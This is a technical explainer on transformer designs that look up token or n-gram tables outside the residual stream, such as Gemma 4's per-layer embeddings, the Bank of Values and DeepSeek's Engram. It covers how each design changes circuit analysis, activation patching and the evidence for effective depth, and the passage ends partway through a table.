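E4B clearly depends on the token-specific part of the table, but the pattern of scores is weak evidence about what the table stores. The score hardly changed on PIQA, where the model writes nothing and is scored only on which of two given answers it finds more probable. On GPQA Diamond and AIME, the model could write thousands of tokens of reasoning, so small errors at each token were more likely to derail the answer. The 23% score on GPQA is about what guessing among four options would give, but it could also reflect answers that broke down before reaching a choice, since an answer without the required final line is marked wrong.

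As with other mean ablations, the replacement may be unlike anything the layers usually receive, because the average gives rare and common tokens equal weight. The ablation also doesn't remove PLE entirely, since the projection of the main embedding still supplies each layer with token-specific content through the same gate. The fall in the scores therefore measures the value of the table's specific entries to an already trained model. A model without any per-layer input might do worse or, after retraining, much better.

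Most of the table is specific to individual tokens. The layer averages account for 8.1% of its total squared size, though the share in single layers ranges from 0.2% to 33.7%. To measure how many dimensions the token-specific part occupies, Liu and colleagues ranked the directions in each layer's 256-dimensional space by how much of the variation between tokens each captures. Capturing 90% of that variation takes between 212 and 227 directions, so the stored vectors use nearly all the available dimensions.

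After the gate and the projection back to the stream, capturing 90% of the variation takes between 1 and 205 directions, depending on the layer, with a median of 158. Where one direction is enough, the table contributes little more than one number per token. This count is more useful for circuit analysis than the count before the gate, because it describes what can reach the stream. It is based on the gates' average behaviour over a sample of text and artificial inputs, and it ignores the final normalisation, so a particular text may use more or fewer directions.

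### One code for all layers

A table with 42 vectors per token might seem to send 42 unrelated messages into the stream. The compression results suggest that they are closely related. The method that Liu and colleagues propose, called OPTIC, stores one short code of 161 bytes for each token. The code selects entries from shared lists, and these form a vector $s_t$ of 644 numbers. Each layer then has its own fixed matrix and constant vector, which reconstruct the PLE vector for that layer:

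$$e^{\ell}[t] \approx A_{\ell}\, s_t + b_{\ell}.$$

With compression to about a hundredth of the original size, E4B kept 97.8% of its uncompressed performance, averaged over the seven benchmarks. A version that used nearly the same total space but gave each token a separate five-byte code at every layer kept 79.3%. At about a thousandth of the original size, or roughly 21 bytes per token including the matrices, OPTIC kept 84.1%.

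If one vector per token is nearly enough to reproduce its per-layer embeddings, the token in effect has a second, hidden embedding $s_t$, and each layer receives a different linear transformation of it through the side pathway. These transformations are fixed, so a researcher could compare the matrices $A_{\ell}$ to find which layers receive similar information. The projection of the main embedding has the same form apart from its normalisation, with $E[t]$ in place of $s_t$. One could then think of PLE as a wider embedding that no component overwrites, with each layer receiving part of it.

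Benchmark scores support this hypothesis about the table's structure only indirectly, because the reconstruction can miss details that these seven tasks don't need. Results were also weaker in E2B, which kept 89.1%. The shared vector cannot be very small. In a comparison that used a simpler starting point for the fit, performance fell from 95.1% to 70.6% when Liu and colleagues limited each layer to 20 dimensions of the vector and kept the codes fixed. They note that sharing a code changes how the available bytes are divided between codes and matrices, so the advantage may not come only from the relation between layers.

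### A related model that does better without the table

Schechter Vera and colleagues found that removing the table improved a model. EmbeddingGemma 2 turns a text, image, recording or video into a single vector, so that a search system can find items with similar meaning. Its text model has 24 layers and 271 million parameters. It keeps the gate and the addition to the stream, but its per-layer content comes only from the input embedding:

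$$c_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{norm}\big( P^{\ell} x_i^{0} \big),$$

where $x_i^{0}$ is the token embedding or soft token that enters the first layer. In their comparison, leaving out the table reduced the cost and raised the quality.

This result is compatible with the collapse of E4B's scores because the experiments differed in both training and task. Liu and colleagues damaged the table of a finished model and ran it without further training. Schechter Vera and colleagues started from a pretrained Gemma 4 model, removed the table, and trained the result on about 2.9 trillion tokens, so the other weights could adjust to compensate. The training was also for a different task. E4B has to choose the exact next token thousands of times in a row, while EmbeddingGemma 2 averages its final stream vectors over all positions and needs to capture only the overall meaning.

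Much of EmbeddingGemma 2's training data consists of images, audio and video, for which a token table has no specific entries, whereas the projection treats all inputs alike. The projection is also wider relative to the model. It has 512 entries per layer, the same as the stream, so it can pass on the whole input embedding, while E4B's projection has to fit 2,560 entries into 256. Even at Gemma 4's width of 256, a token table covering the full vocabulary for 24 layers would take 1.6 billion parameters, about six times as many as the text model has.

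Settling the table's value for text generation would require comparing two generators trained from scratch, one with a table and one with only the projection. Neither study includes this comparison. EmbeddingGemma 2 does show that per-layer input can be useful without a separate table, at least in an embedding model.

EmbeddingGemma 2 removes the table, but every layer still receives the input embedding by a route outside the residual stream. Patching the stream between two different tokens therefore leaves the old token's projection in place, as in the worked example, and the same is now true of patches between two images. The complete state consists of the current stream and the stream that entered the first layer.

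### STEM: a lookup inside the MLP

PLE leaves the MLP intact and adds its own write afterwards. STEM, short for Scaling Transformers with Embedding Modules, puts the token lookup inside the MLP. The gated MLPs of many recent models compute

$$m_i = W_{down}\big( \phi(W_{gate}\, x_i) \odot (W_{up}\, x_i) \big),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. Each neuron multiplies two numbers, both computed from the stream. STEM replaces the second with an entry from a table for that layer:

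$$m_i = W_{down}\big( \phi(W_{gate}\, x_i) \odot V^{\ell}[t_i] \big).$$

Like PLE, STEM multiplies a gate computed from the residual stream by a context-free vector from a table, then uses a matrix to map the product back to the stream. But the PLE vector has 256 entries and is used in a layer that already has a full MLP. In STEM, the looked-up vector is as wide as the MLP's hidden layer and supplies one of the two factors for every neuron, so the MLP has no output without it.

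A neuron's activation therefore depends on the token's table entry as well as the stream state. Suppose the stream gives a neuron a gate value of 2, and the table holds 3 for token A and −1 for token B. The neuron's activation is then 6 at A and −2 at B, so it pushes the stream in opposite directions for the two tokens even though the stream state is the same. Virtual weights from earlier components to this neuron can describe only the gate, which doesn't determine the sign of what the neuron writes.

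Such a neuron is easier to study than an ordinary one in one respect, because a researcher can read off its factor for every token in the vocabulary without running the model and see which tokens give it the strongest effect. The component as a whole still writes to the stream as usual, so direct logit attribution works. Patching the stream before the MLP causes the same problem as it does with PLE, because the neurons combine the new gate with the old token's entries.

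Other designs put the table elsewhere, for example in the values that attention heads move. Names don't reliably distinguish these designs. "Per-layer embeddings" means a token table plus a projection in Gemma 4, only the table in the compression study, and only a projection in EmbeddingGemma 2. Applying a result about PLE to another model requires checking which input the per-layer vector comes from, whether the stream gates it, and whether it enters the stream directly or through another component.

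### Later layers reuse earlier keys and values

E2B and E4B have another side pathway, which is easy to overlook because it is usually described as a way to save memory. In 20 of E2B's 35 layers and 18 of E4B's 42, the heads compute only their own queries and reuse the keys and values of an earlier layer. Gemma 3n does the same in 15 of 35 layers in its default configuration.

The sharing layers are the last layers of the model. Gemma 4 alternates between local layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens, and global layers, which attend to the whole text. Each sharing layer uses the keys and values of the last layer of its own kind that computes them. E2B has four local layers before each global one, so among layers 16 to 35, the local layers use the keys and values from layer 14 and the global layers use those from layer 15. In E4B, the local and global layers among layers 25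 to 42 use those from layers 23 and 24, respectively.

A global head in layer 30 of E2B therefore copies

$$v_j = W_V^{15}\, \mathrm{norm}\big(x_j^{14}\big)$$

from position $j$, where $x_j^{14}$ is the stream as it was when it entered layer 15. Whatever layers 15 to 29 have since written at position $j$ has no influence on what the head copies from there or how strongly it attends to it. Keys and values are the only way for one position to affect another, so after layer 15 the stream at an earlier position no longer matters for any later position.

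Patching the stream at a name in the middle of a prompt, anywhere after layer 15 of E2B, therefore has exactly zero effect on the prediction at the end. In a standard model, a researcher might conclude from this result that attention had already moved the relevant information to the final position. That conclusion doesn't follow in E2B, because a head in layer 30 may still copy the information from the stored values, which the patch doesn't change.

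The complete intermediate state after layer 20 thus consists of the stream, the token identities, and the keys and values of layers 14 and 15. Using the same token in both prompts removes the PLE problem but not the problem of stored keys and values. Even a patch at the final position alone is slightly inconsistent, because later heads at that position can attend to its own stored key and value, which still come from the original run.

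The sharing also simplifies some of the tracing. For heads in the last 20 layers of E2B, only components in the first 14 layers can contribute through the keys or values, so any composition with later components must be Q-composition. If layer 25 contains a typical induction head, for instance, the previous-token head it relies on must come before layer 15. A score computed from the weights should combine the query matrix of layer 25 with the key matrix of layer 14 or 15, because layer 25 uses no key matrix of its own.

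The larger Gemma 4 models have no per-layer embeddings, and the technical report mentions sharing between layers only for E2B and E4B. The larger models instead save memory by using each key as the value too in their global layers. The key comes from the current stream, so this isn't a side pathway. But because the key is also the value, a write that changes where such a head attends can also change what it copies.

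In the small models, the two side pathways interact. PLE adds a vector at every position in every layer, but in E2B, the vectors added at earlier positions can reach the final prediction only through the stored keys and values, and only if they enter the stream before layer 15. The vectors for the other 21 of the 35 layers, three-fifths of the table, can affect the prediction only at the final position. A researcher tracing how a word in the middle of the prompt influences the answer can therefore leave those 21 lookups out of the circuit for that word.

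## Attention values looked up by token: value embeddings and the Bank of Values

In Gemma 4 and STEM, the token tables feed the stream or the MLP, and attention heads still move content from the stream. Related designs change the value vectors themselves, so that some or all of the content a head moves depends on the identity of the token it attends to, regardless of what earlier layers have written at that position.

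### From first-layer values to token tables

An early version comes from Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Value Residual Learning*. They suspected that the original token information becomes diluted in deep layers as the stream fills with context. In their design, the heads in each layer therefore mix their own values with those of the first layer:

$$v_j^{\ell} = \lambda_1^{\ell}\, W_V^{1} x_j^{0} + \lambda_2^{\ell}\, W_V^{\ell} x_j^{\ell-1} .$$

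The two weights are plain numbers, either fixed or learned. Since $x_j^0$ is the token's embedding, the added term does not depend on context. In models of up to 468 million parameters, this design matched a standard transformer's loss with about 16% fewer parameters or 20% less training data. It also lowered the loss in a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

The benefit depends on where the token information enters. In an eight-layer model, averaging each layer's values with the first layer's lowered the loss from 2.739 to 2.712. Doing the same with queries or keys raised the loss slightly. Mixing in the second layer's values, which already contain context, made almost no difference. When Zhou and colleagues instead added the embedding back to the stream with learned weights, the best loss was 2.722, compared with 2.705 when they mixed the values with learned weights. Deep layers apparently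 benefit from the original token mainly when it is in the values that attention moves between positions.

In one variant, the last three of the eight layers used only the first layer's values. This model had three fewer value matrices than the standard model but a lower loss, 2.696. Mixing five parts first-layer value with one part contextual value in those layers lowered the loss further, to 2.687. But when every layer used the first layer's values, the model needed about 12% more parameters to match a standard transformer.

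Value embeddings replace the first layer's values with a separate learned table. They spread through two open-source projects: modded-nanogpt, a contest to train a small GPT model as fast as possible, and nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's compact code for training a chat model. snimu (2025), in *modded nanogpt value embeddings*, describes the contest version, in which learned weights again combine the two parts:

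$$v_j = \lambda_0\, W_V x_j + \lambda_1\, E[t_j] .$$

The 16-layer contest model had three such tables, each shared by one early and one late layer. Adding two more tables cut about 21 seconds from a training run of roughly 24 minutes.

snimu (2025), in *modded nanogpt lambdas*, recorded the learned weights in one training run. The table's share was around 10% in the first three layers, 25% in layers 13 and 14, and 45% in layer 15, the last. These shares ignore the lengths of the vectors, so the actual contributions may differ. A small weight also doesn't make a lookup useless, because removing the lookups from the early layers made training less efficient.

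In nanochat, every other layer has value embeddings, and a gate computed from the stream replaces the constant weight. According to the code shown in Mintlify's *gpt model*, the value is

$$v_j = W_V x_j + 2\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(G\, x_j[1{:}32]\big)\, e[t_j] .$$

The matrix $G$ takes the first 32 entries of the stream vector and returns one gate value between 0 and 2 for each key-value head. Each gate value scales the looked-up vector its head receives but, unlike the gate in PLE, cannot change the vector's direction.

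Implementations differ in the size of the table. *MoME* (2026) describes a table in which every head has its own slice for every token. In the nanochat model in *TokEval* (2026), the table stores only 128 entries per token at each layer, and a learned matrix expands them to the 1,536 entries that the 12 heads use, so all the heads in a layer share the same 128 dimensions of token information.

### Removing the contextual value

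These mixtures raise the question of whether deep layers need the contextual part at all. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, tested this and proposed a design they call the Bank of Values. In the last third of the layers, it replaces the standard value with a table lookup:

$$\text{standard: } v_j = W_V\, x_j \qquad\qquad \text{Bank of Values: } v_j = \gamma\, E_v[t_j] .$$

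Here $x_j$ is the normalised stream vector, and $E_v$ has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each of these layers has its own table $E_v$ and learned number $\gamma$. The queries and keys still come from the stream. The model no longer needs to cache values in these layers because it can look them up again from the token IDs.

The design came from experiments on a 12-layer model with 135 million parameters, trained on about 2 billion tokens. The table below gives validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of text using the model's predictions. A "projected embedding" is the token's original embedding multiplied by the value matrix of the layer that uses it.

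| Value vector | Layers changed | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contextual value | none | none | 0.854 |
| Contextual value with a learned weight | last 4 | learned | 0.858 |
| First-layer value | all 12 | fixed at 1 | 0.872 |
| First-layer value | last 4 | learned | 0.847 |
| Projected embedding | every second layer | learned | 0.849 |
| Projected embedding | last 4 | learned | 0.845 |
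| Projected embedding plus contextual value | last 4 | learned | 0.845 |

Removing context from the values therefore helped in the last four layers but hurt when applied to all 12. Once the last four layers had the projected embedding, adding the contextual value back made no difference. He and colleagues report one loss per variant, so gaps of 0.001 or 0.002 may be noise, but the improvement over the standard model is several times larger.

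The learned weights support the same conclusion. When the model could use both values, it learned a much larger weight for the context-free one, exceeding 10 in the last layer. In several layers, the contextual weight was nearly zero. A large weight doesn't always mean a large contribution, because the vector it multiplies may be small. In the variant with the projected embedding, however, both inputs are normalised and go through the same value matrix, so the weights are roughly comparable.

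In the contextual-only variant, where the last four layers had no other value, training also pushed the weight on the contextual value towards zero or below, and the loss rose only from 0.854 to 0.858. Deep heads in this small model may already have had little use for contextual values. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about larger models, whose deep layers might do more with context.

### The larger comparison

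He and colleagues then trained a 24-layer model at the 780-million-parameter scale on 100 billion tokens, once with standard attention and once with the Bank of Values. With the Bank of Values, the loss fell from 0.671 to 0.663 bits per byte, and the average score on 21 benchmarks, adjusted for guessing, rose from 0.334 to 0.351. Scores were higher on 16 of the benchmarks.

The size of 780 million parameters leaves out the new tables. The model has 24 layers, a stream width of 1,536 and a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, so the eight tables contain

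$$8 \times 32{,}768 \times 1{,}536 \approx 403 \text{ million}$$

numbers. With the eight value matrices gone, the Bank of Values model has about 1.16 billion parameters in total. The comparison matches the number of training tokens, and computing costs are slightly lower with the tables, but the standard model has far fewer parameters to store information in.

A shorter comparison at the same scale helps separate the effect of removing context from the effect of adding parameters. The three models below had the same computing budget, enough for about 8 billion tokens.

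| Values in the last third of layers | Loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contextual value | 0.722 | 0.260 |
| Projected embedding | 0.719 | 0.259 |
| Bank of Values table | 0.714 | 0.272 |

The projected embedding requires no extra parameters and performed about as well as standard attention, so removing the context did almost no harm, but most of the gain came only with the tables. He and colleagues consider the two context-free versions equally expressive and suggest that the tables did better partly because they needed less compute per token, which allowed more training. However, the version with tables trained on only about 2% more tokens (8.39 billion against 8.19 billion). The tables' extra capacity seems a more likely explanation, since each row can take any value, whereas the projection has to derive every token's vector from a shared embedding with a single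 matrix.

The scores on individual benchmarks are unstable. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the Bank of Values was slightly worse than standard attention after the short training run but 8.6 percentage points better after the long one. On a set of logic puzzles from law school admission tests, it went from 2.6 points better to 11.3 points worse. A task in which the model repeats words according to instructions contributed about a quarter of the long run's average gain, with its score rising from 0% to 9.4%. The average is more informative than any one score, but it comes from a single pair of models.

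There is also no evidence yet for larger models. He and colleagues trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and their benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, so the results don't show how the design handles long documents or long generated answers, where it is meant to save memory. For a single text, the tables take up less space than the cached values they replace only when the text has more tokens than the vocabulary, which here has 32,768.

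Kang (2026), in *Memory Attention*, found that taking values only from a token table raised a 24-layer model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the loss per word) from 31.8 to 32.9 and lowered its average accuracy from 41.1% to 40.3%. This looks like the opposite of He et al.'s result, but Kang's parameter counts imply that all 24 layers had a table, and He et al. also found that a table in every layer made the loss significantly worse. The two studies therefore agree that early layers need context in their values.

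### What disappears from the circuit

He and colleagues measured losses and benchmark scores, not circuits. The effects on circuit analysis described here follow from their equations, and how much they matter in practice still needs to be tested on a trained model.

In a Bank of Values layer, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$a_i = \gamma\, W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, E_v[t_j] .$$

Suppose an earlier component writes a vector $u_j$ to the stream at position $j$. In a standard layer with the normalisation scale held fixed, this would add $A_{ij} W_O W_V u_j$ to the head's output through the value. The equation above has no such term, so V-composition, in which an earlier component changes what a later head moves, is exactly zero for every earlier component. Q- and K-composition remain because the attention weights $A_{ij}$ still depend on the stream at both positions.

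This makes the path expansion much shorter. The two-layer attention-only model with 12 heads per layer had 169 paths to the logits, of which 144 went through a head in each layer. If the second layer uses a Bank of Values, those 144 paths disappear, leaving 25: the direct path, 12 through first-layer heads, and 12 that begin in the second layer's table. The attention scores of the second-layer heads are as complicated as before.

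In the 24-layer model, the change affects layers 17 to 24. Even if earlier layers have determined from the context that "bank" means the side of a river, a head in these layers that attends to "bank" delivers the same vector as it would in a text about money. If a later position needs the river meaning as content, some head has to move it there before layer 17.

Context can still influence later positions through the attention weights. When the stream at "bank" indicates a river, a head might attend less to "bank" and more to "water". But a head has only one weight for each pair of positions, which limits how it can pass on information computed at an earlier position. A circuit that builds a fact from several words and moves it to the end of the prompt would have to move it within the first two-thirds of the model's layers.

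### Patching changes where the head attends

In the induction example from the two-layer models, the text "Ka zim ran Ka" should continue with "zim". The induction head attends to "zim" because an earlier head has marked that position as coming after "Ka". Suppose the induction head is in a Bank of Values layer, and a researcher replaces the stream at "zim" with the stream at the same position in "Ka mot ran Ka".

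The patched position still carries the mark for "Ka", so the head's attention stays at about 98% (with the scores assumed earlier). A standard head would copy "mot", but the Bank of Values head looks up the original token and still outputs "zim". The head depends entirely on the content of that position, yet the patch has no effect, which would normally suggest that the head doesn't use that content.

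If the patch instead comes from "Lo zim ran Ka", the position carries a mark for "Lo", so the match fails and attention to "zim" drops to about 2%. The head then delivers much less of the vector for "zim" and more of the vectors for other tokens in the text. No patch to the stream can make the head deliver a vector for a token that isn't in the text.

To change the content a head moves, the researcher has to replace the looked-up row. Replacing the row for "zim" with the row for "mot" changes what the head moves without changing its attention in that layer. Patching the stream at "zim" changes only how strongly the head attends to that token, whereas in a standard model it would also change what the head moves.

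Every layer in the last third works this way, so the conclusion extends beyond a single head. If patching an earlier position in these layers changes the final prediction, the effect must have passed through the keys at some point. In a standard model, it could have passed through the values alone, so researchers have to patch keys and values separately to find out.

### A table that describes the whole head

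In a standard deep layer, the expanded OV circuit $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ shows how a token's embedding would affect the logits if a head moved it. But by that depth the stream also contains everything earlier layers have written, and the head moves part of that too. The table covers only one of many sources. In a Bank of Values layer, there is only one source. Let $E_v^h$ hold head $h$'s slice of the value table, with one column per token. Then

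$$\gamma\, W_U W_O^h E_v^h$$

gives the head's direct effect on every output logit for every token it can attend to, apart from the scale of the final normalisation. The same table applies to all texts. With a vocabulary of 32,768 it has about 1.1 billion entries for each head, but a researcher can compute the column for a single token without building the rest.

The table also makes direct logit attribution more precise. A head's contribution to a logit is a sum of table entries, one for each position, weighted by attention. If a head raises the logit of "zim", the researcher can see which earlier tokens were responsible and by how much, without tracing the values back through earlier layers. The eigenvalue test for copying that Elhage and colleagues used on one-layer models would also cover everything the head can move.

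The attention pattern still has to be explained, and it can depend on all the earlier layers. The table also shows only direct effects on the logits. Later MLPs and the queries and keys of later heads also read what a head writes, so a row that looks meaningless in terms of logits may be useful to one of them. The last layer is the simplest case, because only its own MLP comes between its heads and the final state.

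### When contextual and looked-up values add

Most designs in this family keep both kinds of content. If the weights are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the output of a head splits exactly into two parts:

$$a_i = \alpha\, W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j \;+\; \beta\, W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, e[t_j] .$$

The right-hand part has the same kind of readable table as the Bank of Values. The left-hand part allows V-composition as usual, scaled by $\alpha$. Patching the stream at the source position changes only the left-hand part. With the last-layer shares from the modded-nanogpt run, and assuming both vectors have equal length, patching "mot" over "zim" would make the head deliver 55% "mot" and 45% "zim", a mixture that occurs in neither of the original runs.

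In such a model, reading the value matrix alone can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues compared each layer's own values with the first-layer values it received. The two were least similar in the layers that relied most on the first-layer values, which suggests that training had made the value matrix correct those values. A head could therefore appear not to copy the token it attends to, because the looked-up values already copy it.

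The gate in nanochat reads the first 32 entries of the stream, so an earlier component can also change how much of the looked-up vector a head receives by writing to those entries. The usual score for V-composition doesn't include this effect. The gate also gives the stream a partly privileged basis, because if a rotation mixed those 32 entries with the rest, the gate would have to read all the entries.

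Kang's Memory Attention takes the contextual part from the key instead of a separate value matrix:

$$v_j = W_K x_j + \mathrm{norm}(E[t_j]) .$$

In the same 24-layer setting, this combination reached a perplexity of 29.8, compared with 31.8 for standard attention and 32.9 for the table alone. Both versions with a table have 526 million parameters, while the standard model has 336 million. Because the two table versions are the same size, the difference between them is good evidence that context in the values helps when every layer uses the design. The gain over standard attention may come partly from the added parameters.

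The contextual part of this head has the OV matrix $W_O W_K$. Patching the stream at the source position therefore tests both where the head attends and what it moves, as in the larger Gemma 4 models that use keys as values. The patch doesn't change the looked-up part.

Some side pathways into the values carry context. Burns, Fukai and Earls (2024), in *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning*, add each head's values to those of the head with the same index in the next layer. The values passed on from the first layer depend only on the tokens, but those from the second layer also contain information that first-layer heads have moved between positions. In a language model with 8 million parameters, this change raised the average probability of the right name in prompts like the one about Mary and John from about 7% to 41%, although the validation loss barely changed.

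V-composition still occurs in this design, with an extra route. A third-layer head receives first-layer output through its own value matrix and through the second layer's, so a researcher needs to add both products to find the direct connection. Patching the stream just before the third layer misses the second route, because the second layer has already computed its values. In a model with value embeddings, a token ID is enough to restore the missing content, but here the researcher has to save the second layer's values from the other run and patch them too.

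## Stored word-sequence memory: Engram and its successors

The tables in Gemma 4, STEM and the Bank of Values have one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, instead stores vectors for sequences of two or three tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues introduced it in January 2026 in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They reason that much of language consists of names and set phrases, and that a standard transformer has to use several early layers of attention and MLPs to recognise these each time they appear. A table could supply the result in one step and leave those layers free for other work. If so, the early steps of many circuits would no longer be in the heads and neurons where researchers look for them.

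### From the last few tokens to the stream

Their main model, Engram-27B, has 30 layers, with Engram modules in layers 2 and 15. At each position $i$, a module works as follows:

1. It replaces each token ID with a canonical one, so that variants such as "Apple" and " apple" share an ID. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two canonical IDs, and separately the last three, and passes each sequence through eight hash functions. A hash function turns a sequence into a row number by fixed arithmetic, without any learning. Each of the 16 functions has its own table, so the module fetches 16 rows.
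3. It joins the rows end to end into one memory vector $e_i$.
4. Two learned matrices turn this vector into a key and a value, $k_i = W_K e_i$ and $v_i = W_V e_i$. Despite the names, no attention head uses them.
5. The module compares the key with the current stream vector to get a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left( \frac{\mathrm{norm}(x_i)^\top\, \mathrm{norm}(k_i)}{\sqrt d} \right).$$

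6. It multiplies the value by the gate, adds the output of a short convolution, and writes the result to the stream before the layer's attention block:

$$y_i = \alpha_i v_i + \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(\mathrm{norm}(\alpha v))\big)_i .$$

SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function, and the convolution is a weighted sum over the current position and a few earlier ones.

Hashing is necessary because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ three-token sequences, too many for each to have its own row. Different sequences therefore share rows. If a billion sequences shared a table of 2 million rows, each row would serve about 500 of them. But the chance that two given sequences share all eight of their rows would be about 1 in $10^{50}$, so the joined vector still identifies the sequence. An individual row has no single meaning, which makes these tables harder to interpret than a table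 of value embeddings.

The gate is one number, so it scales the value without changing its direction. Normalised vectors have length $\sqrt d$, so the argument of the sigmoid is $\sqrt d$ times the cosine between state and key, ignoring learned scale weights. With 2,560 dimensions, a cosine of 0.06 opens the gate to about 0.95, and a cosine of −0.06 closes it to about 0.05. For unrelated vectors, the gate would typically fall between 0.27 and 0.73. The module therefore lets in a good part of the memory unless training has given the keys a negative cosine with the states in which the memory is unhelpful.

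In Engram-27B, the convolution combines the values at positions $i$, $i-3$, $i-6$ and $i-9$. Each value depends on up to three tokens, so together they cover the last 12. Normalising after the gate cancels any overall scaling, as in Gemma 4's per-layer embeddings, so $\mathrm{norm}(\alpha v)$ is the same as $\mathrm{norm}(v)$ unless the gate is almost exactly zero. According to the published equation, the convolution therefore passes on stored content even where the gate has nearly closed. This probably matters little in practice, since removing the convolution hardly raised the loss in an ablation.

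### Neighbouring tokens without attention

Engram lets information about earlier tokens reach the current position without attention, through a retrieved vector that depends on neighbouring tokens. Even if every attention head attended only to the current position, a model with Engram could still use the last three tokens to predict the next one, or the last 12 if the convolution is included.

A researcher who finds information about "Princess of" in the stream at "Wales" would normally look for a head that attends to earlier positions, but in an Engram model there may be no such head. The content $v_i$ is the same wherever that three-token sequence occurs, just as a per-layer embedding is the same wherever its token occurs. Only the gate depends on the wider context. If the module were in layer 1, where no head has run yet, the stream would contain only the current token's embedding, and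 the gate would depend on the same few tokens as the content.

As with per-layer embeddings, patching the residual stream doesn't change the lookups, which still use the tokens of the original text. To avoid a mismatch here, the two prompts need the same tokens at the patched position and the two positions before it, or the 11 before it if the model has the convolution. The problem ends sooner than in Gemma 4 because nothing looks up token IDs after the module in layer 15. From then on, the streams at all positions together form a complete intermediate state again.

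### The evidence for greater effective depth

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram-27B with a model without memory. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs (experts) and runs only a few for each token. Both have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on 262 billion tokens. Engram-27B has 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72, and uses the freed parameters for a memory of 5.7 billion parameters.

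The validation loss fell from 1.634 to 1.622. The score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 48.8% to 50.7%, and the score on the reasoning benchmark BBH rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. Surprisingly, the lookup table helped reasoning more than recall. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to greater "effective depth", meaning that early layers no longer have to piece together familiar phrases, so more layers remain for reasoning.

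The Engram paper illustrates the idea with an earlier study of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". In that study, researchers decoded a standard model's state at "Wales" into text after each layer. The text described a country in the United Kingdom at layers 1 and 2, a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6. A lookup could shorten this sequence but not replace all of it. If each word is one token, the last three tokens are "Princess of Wales", which identifies the title but not its holder. The convolution can add a stored vector for "Diana," from three positions earlier, but the model still has to combine the two.

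To test the idea, Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its prediction and the model's final one, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was lower in the Engram models, especially in the early layers.

They also compared layers of the two models by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the states of two layers for the same set of inputs, one input per row. The products $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then contain the similarity of every pair of inputs in each layer, and

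$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

where HSIC measures how far two such tables agree. CKA is 1 if both layers arrange the inputs in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. For each Engram layer, Cheng and colleagues averaged the numbers of the five most similar layers in the other model, weighted by similarity. Layer 5 of Engram-27B corresponded to about layer 12 of the model without memory.

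Averaging the five most similar layers exaggerates depth for the lowest layers. If we compared a model with itself, the five layers most similar to layer 1 would probably be layers 1 to 5, with an average near 3. Layer 5 is far enough from the bottom to avoid this, so the shift from 5 to 12 needs another explanation.

The best place for the memory fits the same account. In a 12-layer model with a loss of 1.808, adding a single 1.6-billion-parameter module at layer 2 lowered the loss to 1.770. Placing it at layer 1 or at deeper layers gave higher losses than layer 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the gate needs one round of attention to judge the context, but that by the deeper layers the model has already done the work the memory would save. Splitting the same memory between layers 2 and 6 gave a slightly lower loss of 1.768. However, an early position would also be best for content that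 saves no work, because more layers can use it.

### Skipped work or different work?

The lens and CKA results show that some information is available earlier, but not whether the model skips a computation it would otherwise perform or does something different.

A table indexed by the last few tokens is a natural place to store which token usually comes next. The product $W_U W_V e_i$ would then act like the bigram table of the zero-layer model, extended to three-token sequences. The logit lens would show a good guess right after layer 2, although the model had not identified any person or place. To test this, one could subtract the memory's write from the stream before applying the lens. If that removed the gap between the two models, the early prediction would come mostly from stored statistics.

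CKA has a related weakness. Two sets of states can score as similar even if the layers that produced them have little in common. For example, a lookup that gives every name its own vector separates the names at once, and a standard model may separate them in a similar way after many layers. Cheng and colleagues also compared states only at the last tokens of named entities, where a phrase memory can help most. The correspondence between layers 5 and 12 was therefore shown only for names and may not hold for other text.

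To show that the model skips work, researchers would need to look for the components that normally do that work. Standard models have heads that attend to the previous token and neurons that respond to particular phrases. If these were weaker or absent in a matched model with memory, that would directly support the effective-depth account. The benchmark gains are consistent with this account, as is an improvement from 84.2% to 97.0% in finding several facts hidden in a long text, measured between checkpoints with equal pretraining loss. But these scores don't show which heads changed or why.

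### A second team removes a layer

In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests on a related design. Lngram takes its lookup keys from the stream instead of from token IDs. A learned matrix projects the stream vector, and each resulting number becomes 1 if positive and 0 otherwise. Each group of four bits forms a symbol with 16 possible values, and short sequences of these symbols select rows. With so few possible symbols, every sequence can have its own row, so there are no collisions.

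This reverses the consequences for patching. The later layers depend only on the streams at all positions, which again form a complete intermediate state, so replacing the streams also replaces the lookups. But attention is no longer the only way context moves between positions, because the row selected at "Wales" also depends on the streams at the two positions before it. Gradient-based attribution misses this route because a small change in the stream usually flips no bit of the address and leaves the row unchanged, which makes the gradient through the address zero almost everywhere.

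In 24-layer models with 2 billion parameters, Lngram raised the lens's divergence at layer 1 but lowered it at most later layers. The CKA shift was about two to three layers in the middle of the model, much smaller than the seven layers that Cheng and colleagues reported for layer 5. The designs and model sizes both differ, and it is unclear which accounts for the smaller shift.

Zheng and colleagues also removed one layer from the model with memory:

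| Model | Layers | Average of five benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
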